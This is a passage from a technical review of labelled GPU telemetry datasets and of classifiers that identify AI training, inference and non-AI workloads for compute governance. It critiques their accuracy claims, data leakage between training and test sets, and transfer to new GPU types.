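Three labelled collections from 2026 cover some of what SuperCloud lacks. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU types, from a laptop GPU to the B200. These include 352 inference runs, 185 non-AI runs and 421 deliberately disguised training runs. They published the workload code, so others can produce similar data, but did not announce a release of the telemetry.

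The recordings from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* are public. They cover 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. There are 930 ordinary recordings and 680 of disguised training, but all come from a single H200. Each contains five seconds of electrical current measured ten million times a second, so a classifier built for NVML readings can't use them directly.

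The closest successor to the SuperCloud data comes from *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which was motivated by AI's effect on power grids. The team logged 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs of models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, taking ten readings a second, the same rate as SuperCloud. Unlike the MIT researchers, they recorded the settings of each run and varied them systematically. They found, for example, that larger batches generally raised power until the GPU approached its limit.

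Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of datasets, list SuperCloud as covering both training and inference, but this is true only of the full log, not of the labelled part. Their own data has a different weakness for anyone who wants to separate the two, because they logged fine-tuning with nvidia-smi and inference with another NVIDIA tool, DCGM. A classifier could learn to recognise the logging tool instead of the workload, for instance from small differences in timing or in how the tools report power. Researchers would need to rule this out before trusting a high score.

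| Collection | Labelled examples | Kinds of work | GPUs | Readings per second | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCloud, labelled part (Tang and colleagues) | 3,430 jobs | Training | V100 | About 10 | Public |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs | Training, inference, non-AI, disguised training | Nine types | 1 | Workload code |
| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | 1,610 recordings | Training, inference, non-AI, disguised training | One H200 | 10 million (current only) | Public |
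| Wang and colleagues | 2,193 runs | Fine-tuning, inference | L40S, A100, H100, H200 | 10 | Code and online explorer; full data promised once the paper is accepted |

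## How accurately classifiers named the model on the SuperCloud data

Two MIT papers from 2022 contain the main results on the labelled SuperCloud jobs. Tang and colleagues used one-minute windows of GPU readings to identify which of 26 networks the GPU was training, and their best classifier was right for 93.0% of test windows. Weiss and colleagues used summaries of whole runs and exceeded 95% accuracy. Guessing would do far worse, since the largest class, Inception4, has only 7% of the jobs. Both groups appear to have put data from GPUs in the same job into both the training and test sets, so their scores probably overstate accuracy on new jobs.

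### From 3,780 readings to 28 numbers

Each window in the challenge data is a table, M, with 540 rows for moments in time and seven columns for sensors. Many of its 3,780 readings are nearly identical to their neighbours. Tang and colleagues got their best result by shrinking the table before classifying it:

1. Standardise the readings. For each one, subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation, so that watts, degrees and megabytes end up on the same scale.
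2. Multiply the table by its transpose, which is the same table turned on its side. The product, MᵀM, has seven rows and seven columns. To get the entry in row i and column j, multiply sensor i's reading by sensor j's at each moment and add up the 540 results.
3. Drop the duplicates. Sensor i times sensor j equals sensor j times sensor i, so only 28 of the 49 entries are distinct. Seven of these multiply a sensor by itself, and 21 combine two different sensors.
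4. Fit a random forest to the 28 numbers. Tang and colleagues tried forests of 50, 100 and 250 trees. They chose between them by ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on nine tenths of the training data, scoring on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a window has only three moments and two sensors, with standardised utilization of 1, 2, 1 and standardised power of 2, 2, 1. The entry for utilization with itself is 1² + 2² + 1² = 6, the entry for power with itself is 2² + 2² + 1² = 9, and the entry for utilization with power is (1 × 2) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 7.

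The order of the rows doesn't affect these sums, so the 28 numbers for each window don't show whether power rose or fell during the minute, or how quickly it fluctuated. The forest reached 93.0% accuracy without that information.

Seven of the 28 numbers also nearly repeat others, some with the opposite sign, because free memory is close to the negative of used memory once both are standardised. That leaves about 21 that carry separate information.

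### Whether the 28 numbers are covariances

Tang and colleagues call the 28 numbers variances and covariances. A variance measures how much one sensor varies around its own average, and a covariance measures how far two sensors vary together. MᵀM contains these quantities only if someone has first subtracted each window's own averages, a step known as centring. Otherwise each entry also depends on how high the readings were:

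(MᵀM)ᵢⱼ = T × (cᵢⱼ + mᵢmⱼ)

T is the number of moments, cᵢⱼ is the covariance of sensors i and j within the window, and mᵢ and mⱼ are their averages in that window. In the small example, the averages are 4/3 and 5/3 and the covariance is 1/9, so the entry for the pair is 3 × (1/9 + 20/9) = 7, almost all of which comes from the product of the averages.

The paper's description suggests that the features combine each window's variation with its average level. Tang and colleagues standardised the data with StandardScaler, a tool from the Python library scikit-learn that takes a flat table and subtracts each column's average over all the rows. To use it, they would have had to flatten the windows into either one row per window or one row per moment. In both cases the tool subtracts an average over thousands of windows, so differences in level between windows remain unless they also centred each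 window separately, which they don't mention. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists a repository for the challenge, and the code there may settle the point.

If the matrix entries were uncentred, they kept information about average levels, so the 93.0% result doesn't show that variation alone identifies a network. For example, if two GPUs drew perfectly steady power, one at the dataset average and the other two standard deviations above it, both would have zero power variance. True covariances could not separate them by power, but their uncentred entries would be 0 and 540 × 2² = 2,160. Memory use often barely changes during a minute of steady training, so the amount of memory in use could be an important clue that true covariances would discard.

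However, reversing the sign of every reading in M does not change the uncentred product MᵀM. A window in which every reading is one standard deviation above average therefore has the same 28 features as one in which every reading is one standard deviation below average.

### Results by method and minute

Tang and colleagues tested four types of classifier, with these results:

| Classifier and input | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
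|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 product features | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, principal components | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine, 28 product features | 67.2% | 73.2% | 70.6–71.7% |
| Support vector machine, principal components | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| XGBoost, 28 product features | not tested | not tested | 88.5% |
| Recurrent network, one layer | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
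| Recurrent network, two layers | 80.5% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, 128 units | 82.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, 256 units | 67.6% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, 512 units | 64.5% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, 512 units, small filters | 66.3% | 71.5% | 75.2% |

The ranges cover five datasets, each containing a separately drawn random minute from every series. XGBoost and the neural networks ran on only the first dataset.

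The best forest misclassified 248 of 3,554 windows from the middle minute and 664 of 3,648 from the first. Most of the other methods also did worst on the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs are still loading and preparing data then, which may look much the same regardless of the network.

Principal component analysis also shrinks a window, by finding the combinations of the 3,780 readings that differ most between windows and discarding the rest. Tang and colleagues tried keeping between 28 and 512 combinations. Unlike the product, this method preserves timing, because a dip in power after ten seconds affects different readings from a dip after 40. Timing should help most in the first minute, when every window starts at the same point in a job. The results fit this explanation. Principal components gave the forest a higher score than the product features only in the first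 minute, and the support vector machine that used them was the only classifier whose best score came from that minute.

The support vector machine did much worse than the forest on the same 28 features, by about 20 points in the middle minute. A likely reason is a difference in scale between the features. Tang and colleagues standardised the readings before multiplying them but describe no second standardisation, so some features could have had a far wider range than others and dominated the distances that a support vector machine typically relies on. The forest's decision trees test one feature at a time, so scale doesn't affect them. If this is the explanation, rescaling the features might close much of the gap, and the low scores are weak evidence about support vector machines in general.

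Like a random forest, XGBoost combines many decision trees, but it adds them one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier trees. Its accuracy was 88.5%, slightly below the random forest's 90.0% on the same dataset.

A recurrent network processes the window one time step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. Tang and colleagues used a type called a long short-term memory network (LSTM), with one copy running forwards through the window and another running backwards. Some versions first applied convolutions, small filters that slide along the series, and shortened the result. This made training almost eight times faster.

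Bigger networks did worse. Increasing the convolutional version from 128 units to 512 cut its middle-minute score from 89.9% to 65.7%. Tang and colleagues think their more complex models may have overfitted, learning details of the training examples that don't apply to other examples. A drop that large could also mean that training went badly.

Unlike the best forest, the recurrent networks had information about the order of events, but they gained little accuracy from it. The best network classified 27 more windows correctly than the forest on the random minute and 33 fewer on the middle minute, out of about 3,550 in each case. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

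### How the recurrent networks' scores were chosen

The comparison also slightly favours the recurrent networks. Tang and colleagues present these figures as test accuracy, but explain in the text that each is the network's best accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back to decide when to stop training. Each network made up to 1,000 passes through the training data, stopping early if the validation score went 100 passes without improving. Picking the best of hundreds of scores favours a pass that happened to suit the validation windows.

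The scores suggest that the validation windows were the test windows. The first-minute test set has 3,648 windows, so every score on it must be a whole number divided by 3,648. The one-layer network's score of 82.57% fits, because 3,012 / 3,648 rounds to 82.57%. All 18 recurrent-network scores fit the size of the matching test set in this way. Only about 36% of percentages with two decimals would fit by chance, so this is strong evidence. The remaining possibility is a separate validation set of exactly the same size.

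If Tang and colleagues chose the stopping point on the test data, the effect on the scores was probably modest. But the gap between the best recurrent network and the best forest is under one point on every minute they tested, so even a modest effect could determine which scores higher.

### Summaries of the whole run

Jobs run for different lengths of time, but most classifiers need the same number of features for every example. Cutting out one minute solves this by ignoring the rest of the run. Weiss and colleagues looked for equally cheap methods that use all of it. They compared three:

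- Divide the series into N equal pieces and take the mean of each.
- Do the same with the standard deviation of each piece.
- Describe the series as a sum of waves, using a Fourier transform, and keep the N largest coefficients.

As a baseline, they also took N consecutive readings from the start, the middle or a random point. Their main results are for N = 100 and N = 1,000, so at ten readings a second the baseline windows lasted about ten or 100 seconds.

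With N = 100 and seven sensors, each series became 700 numbers. Weiss and colleagues rescaled these, reduced them to 256 or 512 principal components and trained a support vector machine, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the seven or nine training series most similar to a new series and returns their most common label.

Either the means or the standard deviations gave the best results for each value of N, and the best classifier reached at least 95% accuracy with them. The Fourier coefficients were second, by a small margin. The best baseline, the middle of the run, reached 90%. Using 1,000 pieces instead of 100 made little difference, so a coarse outline of the run seems to be enough.

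Weiss and colleagues describe their result as 5% better than previous approaches, but that is the gain over their own 90% baseline. Their result is about two points better than the 93.0% that Tang and colleagues had already reached on the middle minute. The baseline was lower because Weiss and colleagues used principal components throughout and never tried the 28 product features. It nearly matches the 89.8% that Tang and colleagues got from a forest with principal components.

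Weiss and colleagues don't state how many classes they used, and 95% would be a weaker result for the ten broad families than for the 26 networks. The two groups' similar baseline scores suggest that both were separating the same 26 networks.

The comparison between the two papers is still rough. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 series, while the middle-minute dataset has 17,767 because Tang and colleagues dropped series shorter than about a minute. Nobody has published a test of both methods on the same series.

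A summary of the whole run is also available only after the job finishes. A centre can use it to review what its machines did last month, but not to move a running job to better-suited hardware. Weiss and colleagues name earlier classification as a goal for future work.

### Where the record stands

Weiss and colleagues, who belong to the team behind the challenge, reached MIT's 95% target the year MIT announced it. Their score still appears to be the highest published on these labels. It may be the source of the 95% that Ansari mistakenly cites as an accuracy for identifying AI training.

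Rahman and Tajdari make a similar unsupported claim, that past work has shown machine learning can be distinguished from other computing when nobody is disguising it. They cite two papers for this. One, by Tang and colleagues, has no labelled examples of other computing. The other is listed as a 2025 paper by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, "Classifying HPC and machine learning workloads from system telemetry", but the link leads to a 2023 paper by the same authors, *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*. That paper does not use SuperCloud data and reports no classifier or accuracy.

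Weakley and colleagues measured how well users at Indiana University used the GPUs in two of its clusters. Across 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs, average utilization was 11%, and 53% of the jobs never used a GPU. To find out what the jobs were for, the researchers used XALT, a tool that records which program files a job runs, and identified 645 different applications. A panel of experts reviewed the applications and users' descriptions of their projects, and judged that 53% of the applications belonged to AI work. These accounted for about 63% of the recorded running time.

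People sorted the Indiana jobs into AI and non-AI using program names and project descriptions. This approach could help classification research because it labels ordinary users' jobs, including the non-AI jobs that the labelled SuperCloud data lack. But the Indiana telemetry would not be detailed enough to use with those labels. It has only a few totals for each process, such as how much of the time the GPU was active and the most memory the process used, with no time series to cut into windows.

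The mistaken citation makes the evidence that AI can be separated from other work seem older and more extensive than it is. Rahman and Tajdari's own results still hold, because they ran non-AI programs themselves.

### GPUs from the same job on both sides of the test

The most serious doubt about the SuperCloud scores is possible leakage between GPUs that worked on the same job, which would let a classifier score well by recognising the job instead of the network.

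The sizes of the challenge datasets suggest that Tang and colleagues split them by series, and Weiss and colleagues don't describe keeping a job's series together either. Weiss and colleagues used scikit-learn's StratifiedShuffleSplit, which keeps the mix of classes the same in the training and test sets but has no option to group series by job. Their training set has 15,584 of the 19,481 series, which is 80% rounded down to a whole number of series.

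How often would a test series then have a sibling, meaning another series from the same job, in the training data? Suppose that a job has k series and that each has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. A given test series has k − 1 siblings. The chance that all of them are in the test set too is 0.2^(k−1), so the chance that at least one is in the training set is:

1 − 0.2^(k−1)

This is 80% for a job with two series, 96% for three and 99% for four. The average labelled job has 5.7 series.

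Many jobs may have used a single GPU and so have no siblings to leak, but the published totals still limit how many series can be isolated, meaning that they have no siblings in the training data. A job with one series always contributes one isolated series. A job with two contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 on average, a job with three contributes 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, and larger jobs contribute even less. On average, there can be no more isolated series than jobs, which is 3,430 out of 19,481, or 18%. At least 82% of the test series in Weiss and colleagues' data should therefore have a sibling in training, however the GPUs were distributed among the jobs. The same calculation gives at least 81% for the middle-minute dataset that Tang and colleagues used.

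These percentages are inferred from the published descriptions and counts. Neither group reports which jobs were on which side of the split, and the calculation would not apply if they used a grouping step that their papers don't mention.

Having a series from another GPU in the same job in the training data doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because it helps only if the two series look alike. In the most common form of multi-GPU training, each GPU has its own copy of the network and works on different examples, but all of them must exchange results before the next step, so their readings should rise and fall together. They would also share the job's batch size, software version and any delays in loading data. But GPUs in one job don't always do equal work, and *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* measures this imbalance on Perlmutter. If one GPU is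 busy and another is idle, training on the idle GPU's series would do little to help a classifier with the busy one's.

Leakage would also make overfitting harder to detect from test scores. Tang and colleagues found that XGBoost made almost no errors on its training data, and concluded that it was overfitting. Overfitting normally lowers the test score, because the peculiarities of the training examples don't recur in the test set. When the same jobs supply both sets, many of those peculiarities do recur, so a classifier that has memorised jobs can still score well. A nearest-neighbour classifier would benefit even more directly, since the training series most similar to a test series may well come from the same job.

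Leakage probably affects the datasets differently. Siblings' windows cover roughly the same moments in the first-minute and middle-minute data, but in the random-minute data they may come from different parts of the run, which makes them less alike. The forest scored 93.0% on the middle minute and 90.0–90.9% on random minutes, as expected if leakage raised the scores. But some random minutes fall near the start of a job, where classification is harder, and that could explain the difference equally well. Siblings alone don't produce a high score, since first-minute windows also line up and the scores on them were low.

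Summaries of whole runs may be the most exposed, because siblings start, pause and finish together, so their sequences of 100 averages could match almost piece by piece. Some of the improvement from 90% to 95% might come from this rather than from better information about the network, but the papers give no way to tell how much.

### What a split by job would settle

Researchers could measure the leakage fairly simply by using the job IDs in the raw logs to assign each whole job to either training or testing. They would also need to group the data by job during cross-validation, or they would choose settings that favour memorising jobs. If the forest still scored about 93%, having data from the same job in both sets had not mattered, whereas a score of 80% would show that roughly 13 points of the published result came from recognising jobs.

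Rahman and Tajdari used this kind of split on their own data and reached 98.2% accuracy, but that result can't show how the SuperCloud scores would change because their task was much simpler, with two possible answers instead of 26.

Splitting by job would also give a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty. If a fifth of the SuperCloud jobs (686) were each counted once, an accuracy of 93% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Treating 3,554 windows as independent gives a margin of less than one point, which is too narrow if windows from the same job tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. The wider margin matters because several of the methods in the table are within two points of each other.

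Accuracy per job is more useful to a computing centre than accuracy per window, because a centre needs one answer for each job. It might also be higher, since the centre could take the most common prediction across a job's GPUs. If four of a VGG16 job's five windows were classified correctly, the job would be too. The published scores count each window separately, so a job with eight GPUs counts eight times as much as a job with one.

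Even if the data were split by job, the test would be easier than real use. The MIT team ran each U-Net about 160 times, and some of those runs may have had identical settings. If so, a test job could be nearly identical to a training job with a different ID. A stricter test would keep every run with a particular batch size out of the training data, as Ates and colleagues did with the inputs to their scientific programs. The SuperCloud labels don't include batch size, so researchers would first have to find another record of it.

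### Networks that the average can hide

Both MIT papers report accuracy only across all the test series, with no scores for individual networks. Because the classes are so uneven in size, very different patterns of error could produce the same 93%.

The four graph networks account for 131 jobs, or 3.8% of the total. If the test windows are distributed like the jobs, a classifier could misidentify every graph network and still have an accuracy of 96%. Its average recall over the 26 classes would be at most 85%, since four classes would have zero recall. A centre could not use such a classifier to find chemistry users training graph networks.

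The 7% of wrong answers could just as well all come from confusing the nine sizes of U-Net with one another. U-Nets make up 42% of the jobs, so the classifier would then get about one U-Net window in six wrong and every other network's windows right.

A confusion matrix would distinguish these cases. Macro-F1, which Rahman and Tajdari report alongside accuracy, would at least have revealed a complete failure on the graph networks.

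## Detecting training across nine GPU types, and transfer to new hardware

Rahman and Tajdari's collection includes inference, non-AI work and newer GPUs, which the labelled SuperCloud data lack. It can therefore be used to test whether a classifier detects training and whether it still works on a GPU type it wasn't trained on. On ordinary workloads, their classifiers made almost no errors, even on GPU types missing from the training data. But most of the programs in those tests had also run on the other GPU types, so the results are better evidence of transfer to new hardware than to new software.

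### Short runs on nine GPU types

Six of the nine types are data-centre GPUs: two versions of the A100, two of the H100, the H200 and the B200. The other three are consumer cards, which proposals for regulating AI hardware mostly don't cover. Rahman and Tajdari included them to test how well a classifier works across different hardware. Each run used one to eight GPUs in a single machine.

| Kind of run | What ran | Runs |
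|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Image networks, GPT-2, fine-tuning of BERT, and language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split across GPUs | 446 |
| Disguised training | Training altered to look like something else | 421 |
| Inference | Mostly language models, plus image classification, speech recognition and image generation | 352 |
| Non-AI | 65 scientific computations, 36 cryptocurrency miners, 36 rendering or video jobs, 34 idle GPUs, 14 others | 185 |
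| Total | | 1,404 |

The paper gives the number of distinct programs as 162, although its counts by category add up to 149 or 152.

These runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, over 65 hours of elapsed time, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Large training runs last for weeks and include events that a three-minute recording could easily miss, such as saving a checkpoint or restarting after a failure.

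### Two decisions instead of one

From each 30-second window of their nine NVML readings, Rahman and Tajdari computed 166 features:

- 117 are simple statistics, 13 for each reading, such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles.
- 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely utilization, power or memory use resembles its own value between one and 20 readings earlier.
- The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilization, the rate at which memory use grows, and how regularly power rises and falls.

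The version recommended for deployment uses two random forests. The first classifies the workload as AI or non-AI. If it is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference.

A single forest with three classes can mistake AI work for non-AI work when it splits the probability between training and inference. For example, if it assigns 33% to training, 32% to inference and 35% to non-AI work, its output is "non-AI", even though the two AI classes total 65%. Classifying the workload as AI or non-AI first avoids this mistake.

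The first forest uses all 166 features. The second leaves out absolute levels, such as mean power, maximum memory use and typical clock speed, because these depend heavily on the GPU. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that the rated power of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs has risen from 300 watts to over 1,400 in four generations. A rule such as "above 280 watts means training" might therefore work on one GPU but not on another.

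Relative measures transfer better between GPUs. Suppose a training program spends half its time at 150 watts and half at 250 on one GPU, and half at 300 and half at 500 on a bigger one. Its mean power doubles from 200 to 400 watts and its standard deviation doubles from 50 to 100, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.25 on both. Dropping the absolute levels also stops an evader from fooling the second forest just by copying the power or memory levels of a chip that does inference.

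This doesn't remove every difference between chips. A faster GPU finishes each training step sooner, which changes the rhythm of the readings, and the first forest still depends on absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari also don't compare results with and without the levels. They say their transfer results come from a "binary" forest but don't say whether this was the two-stage system, so dropping the levels may not have contributed to the good results on new hardware.

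The type of classifier made little difference as long as it could combine features. On the whole collection, the random forest reached 98.2% accuracy, XGBoost 98.1%, and a support vector machine 96.2%. Logistic regression reached only 89.8%. It adds up the evidence from each feature separately, so it can't interpret a power reading differently depending on whether memory use is growing or steady.

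### Which runs the 98.2% covers

People usually quote this study's 98.2% accuracy, which came with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. That result must include at least 413 disguised runs, although Rahman and Tajdari introduce it as a baseline without disguised workloads. According to a footnote, the test covered 1,396 runs, but only 983 of the study's 1,404 runs are ordinary. In the abstract, they also describe the 98.2% as accuracy "across the whole corpus".

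Rahman and Tajdari assigned runs to the training and test sets at random, so the same disguises were in both. Two other papers misdescribe the resulting 98.2% accuracy. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal for sharing data from public clusters, gives it as the accuracy when operators act in good faith. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives it as the average on types of disguise that were absent from training.

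They report separate figures for ordinary runs:

| Accuracy | Runs in the test | What was new to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 98.2% | Ordinary and disguised | The individual run |
| 100% | Ordinary | The individual run |
| 97.6% on average | Ordinary | The program |
| 99.8–100% | Probably ordinary | The GPU type |

The paper doesn't state which runs the last row covers. They probably exclude disguised training, because otherwise the classifier would have done better on unfamiliar hardware than the 98.2% it achieved on familiar hardware.

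The first two rows also suggest that catching disguised training leads to more false positives. Only training runs were disguised, so every false positive is an ordinary inference or non-AI job. A classifier that scores 100% on ordinary runs has no false positives, but the false-positive rate on the full collection was 3.06%. The most likely explanation is that a classifier fitted to disguised runs learns that training can look like inference, and then flags some real inference as well.

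The 3.06% rate applies to each window. With a new window every 15 seconds, a GPU that spends an hour answering chatbot requests produces 239 windows, and the classifier would wrongly flag about seven of them on average. Errors probably cluster in certain programs, so some GPUs would cause far more false alarms than others. A verifier would need to combine many windows before acting.

### Testing on a GPU type left out of training

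Rahman and Tajdari ran two kinds of transfer test. In the first, they fitted a classifier to data from one GPU type and tested it on each of the others. When both types were data-centre GPUs, accuracy was always above 90%. Classifiers fitted to a consumer card did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

A score that low suggests the classifier gave almost every window the same label. If 60% of the windows are training, for example, a classifier that labels them all "not training" is right 40% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari consider this failure irrelevant to governance. That is reasonable, since a regulator could rent data-centre GPUs to collect training data.

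In the second kind of test, which is closer to what a regulator would do, a classifier was fitted to eight GPU types and tested on the ninth, with each type left out in turn. The table compares the results with those of classifiers fitted to some runs from a single GPU type and tested on other runs from the same type.

| GPU type | Architecture | Fitted to the same type | Fitted to the other eight |
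|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB | Ampere | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| A100 80 GB | Ampere | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| H100 80 GB | Hopper | 99.43% | 100.00% |
| H100 NVL | Hopper | 99.52% | 100.00% |
| H200 | Hopper | 99.73% | 100.00% |
| B200 | Blackwell | 99.55% | 99.80% |
| RTX 5090 | Blackwell | 97.57% | 100.00% |
| RTX 5080 | Blackwell | 99.93% | 100.00% |
| RTX 4050 laptop | Ada Lovelace | 95.14% | 100.00% |

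(The text of the paper gives the B200's score as 99.4%, but the table has 99.80%.)

Surprisingly, a classifier fitted to the other eight GPU types always did at least as well on the ninth as one fitted to the ninth alone. One reason is that eight types provide much more data than one. The other is that a program in the test set has probably also run on several of the eight types, so the classifier has seen it before. With data from only one type, the test set may contain the only run of a program, which is then new to the classifier. There are about 11 runs for each ordinary program, and Rahman and Tajdari ran programs across different GPUs unless something such as a lack of memory prevented it.

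If this is right, the classifier's accuracy depends more on having the program in its training data than on having the GPU type there. The overall results also suggest this. Accuracy on ordinary runs was 97.6% when the program was not in the training data, and at least 99.8% when the GPU type was not.

Most of the held-out GPUs also had similar GPUs in the training data. When one A100 was held out, the other remained, and when one of the three Hopper GPUs was held out, the other two remained. The B200 was the only data-centre Blackwell GPU, but two consumer cards share its architecture. Only the RTX 4050, a laptop chip, had no other GPU of its architecture in the training data. A stricter test would hold out all the Hopper or all the Blackwell GPUs at once, which is closer to the situation a regulator faces when a new generation comes out.

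The perfect scores are also less precise than they look. Rahman and Tajdari don't publish the number of runs for each GPU type, but the 983 ordinary runs average about 109 for each of the nine types. A classifier that gets 109 independent runs right could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%.

### Why a variety of hardware helps

A decision tree uses whatever test separates the examples it is given. If they all come from one GPU type, "mean power above 400 watts" might separate training from inference perfectly, and nothing in the data would show that the threshold is specific to that chip. With eight types, the same test would misclassify many windows from smaller GPUs, so the fitting procedure would tend to select features that work on all eight, such as how regularly power rises and falls. Such features also transferred better between the two CPU supercomputers that Gallo and colleagues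 studied.

Training on several GPU types also exposes the classifier to differences in their sensors. The H100 smooths its power readings and the A100 does not, so a classifier trained on both is less likely to depend on fine detail that only the A100 records.

Another possible benefit is that a new GPU is more likely to fall between types the classifier was trained on. That can't be the whole explanation, though. The RTX 4050 has the least memory of the nine and the B200 the most, so each falls outside the range of the other eight, yet the classifier still scored 100% on the RTX 4050 and 99.8% on the B200.

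Rahman and Tajdari give results for one GPU type and for eight, but for no number in between, so it isn't clear how many types a regulator would need, or whether a few very different types would work as well as a larger number of similar ones.

### When the software changes too

None of these tests combined a new GPU type with a new program. In practice, new GPUs and new programs tend to appear together, because people buy new chips to run new models, often with new software libraries and number formats.

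A classifier that works from recordings of electrical current can do badly when only the software changes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published with *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* to new recordings. Both sets of recordings came from an H200 NVL, but the models recorded originally had 4 to 21 billion parameters, while Kimpson's had only 168 million.

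The two classifiers gave very different results on prefill, the part of inference in which a language model reads its prompt. One wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training, while the other, whose training data also included disguised training, flagged all of them. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have predicted either result from the classifiers themselves.

Differences in sampling rate and filtering may have contributed to those errors. For a fairer test, Kimpson made 300 recordings that followed the published design, using the same GPU and probe as for the new workloads. A classifier fitted to these also flagged 100% of prefill windows, so a change of chip or sensor can't explain the failure. A classifier with prefill from the new model in its training data flagged only 4%, but the rate would probably be higher on other recordings, because training and testing used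 the same prefill recording.

Even the day of recording can matter. In a small exploratory test, Kimpson built a model of normal inference from ten windows spread over about four minutes of one run. The model rejected 11% of the rest of that run, but 29% of the same kind of work recorded on other days. Kimpson therefore recommends collecting reference data over several sessions.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports more success with a change of model. Its verifier was trained only on power readings from Llama training runs. It placed training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, close to the Llama runs. Inference and image-network training were further away, and BERT training was near the boundary. But Llama and Qwen both learn to predict the next token, so the change of software was modest. All the data also came from a single-GPU setting.

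Methods for estimating the size of a training run are harder to transfer to new hardware than methods for detecting one, because the estimate depends on absolute amounts of energy. *FLOP around and find out* describes a method for estimating how many arithmetic operations a run performed, the quantity used in legal thresholds for AI training. The method was first developed on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board, where its median error was under 10%. Using it on a pair of V100s required refitting its constants, such as the energy needed for a trillion operations. After refitting, the same kind of linear formula had a median error of 15.1%, or 12.9% with power as its only input. A small neural network had a median error of 10.4%. A regulator who wanted to enforce a threshold this way would have to calibrate the estimator on each new chip, even if the training detector needed no changes.

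### Other makers' chips and larger clusters

Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. They list AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's AI chips as future work.

Power readings may be useful on AMD hardware. Jain and colleagues recorded power on AMD's MI300X and grouped programs by how often each reached various fractions of the chip's rated power. During inference with a Llama model, power use differed visibly between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Dividing by rated power is another way to make chips comparable, but it may not always work, as Hsu and colleagues found with idle power. Jain and colleagues were studying how to manage power use, so their study doesn't show whether a rule for detecting training would carry over from NVIDIA to AMD.

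A more basic obstacle is that other chips may not report the same readings. Red Hat Research, in *NERC GPU Telemetry GPU & Profiling*, lists differences in drivers and available metrics among the challenges of monitoring a research cloud with several GPU types. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a three-stage system for finding faults in supercomputers. Only the first stage could run on a public dataset from elsewhere, partly because the data had no temperature, fan or power readings. That stage still detected memory leaks with an F1 score of 0.921, compared with 0.969 for the system introduced with that benchmark. A training detector that relies on power readings might lose much more accuracy without them.

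The other large gap is scale, because no run in Rahman and Tajdari's collection used more than one machine, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs in many machines. GPUs in different machines communicate over a network, which changes when each GPU works and when it waits. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but they had no data to test this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training hidden among inference, but its data-centre power traces were simulated.

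Real recordings from larger systems exist. *TRACE artifact* draws on labelled workloads run on several nodes of a working cluster, but the operator did not agree to publication of the raw telemetry. The published data include 20,284 synthetic cases, generated to test the paper's own detection rules. The paper warns that the match rate on these "measures internal consistency and not detection".

Rahman and Tajdari also chose every program themselves. Their collection has no inference servers handling many users at once and no large data-processing jobs, both of which are common in real data centres. The false-positive rate on this collection could therefore differ considerably from the rate on a live system.

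*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* argues that better data is lacking because leading AI companies have the scale but probably won't share labels, while independent researchers can label their runs but have little hardware. It suggests starting with publicly funded projects such as Apertus, an open language model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Alps has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200s, a GPU type that Rahman and Tajdari did not use. Labelled telemetry from Alps would let researchers test a classifier on new hardware, new software and a large cluster at the same time.

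## Which signals distinguish one workload from another

A GPU's readings depend mostly on how much arithmetic a program does and how much data it moves between the GPU's memory and its processing cores. Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication, so a second or two of one can look much like the other. Over longer periods, they differ in how their activity rises and falls and in what they keep in memory.

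### Arithmetic and memory traffic

GPUs can multiply numbers far faster than they can fetch them from memory. The roofline model, a standard way to analyse program speed, uses arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Each GPU has a break-even intensity, equal to its peak arithmetic rate divided by its peak memory rate. For the H200 it is about 206 operations per byte, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). Programs below that value are limited by memory speed, because the cores spend time waiting for data, while programs above it are limited by how fast the cores can do arithmetic.

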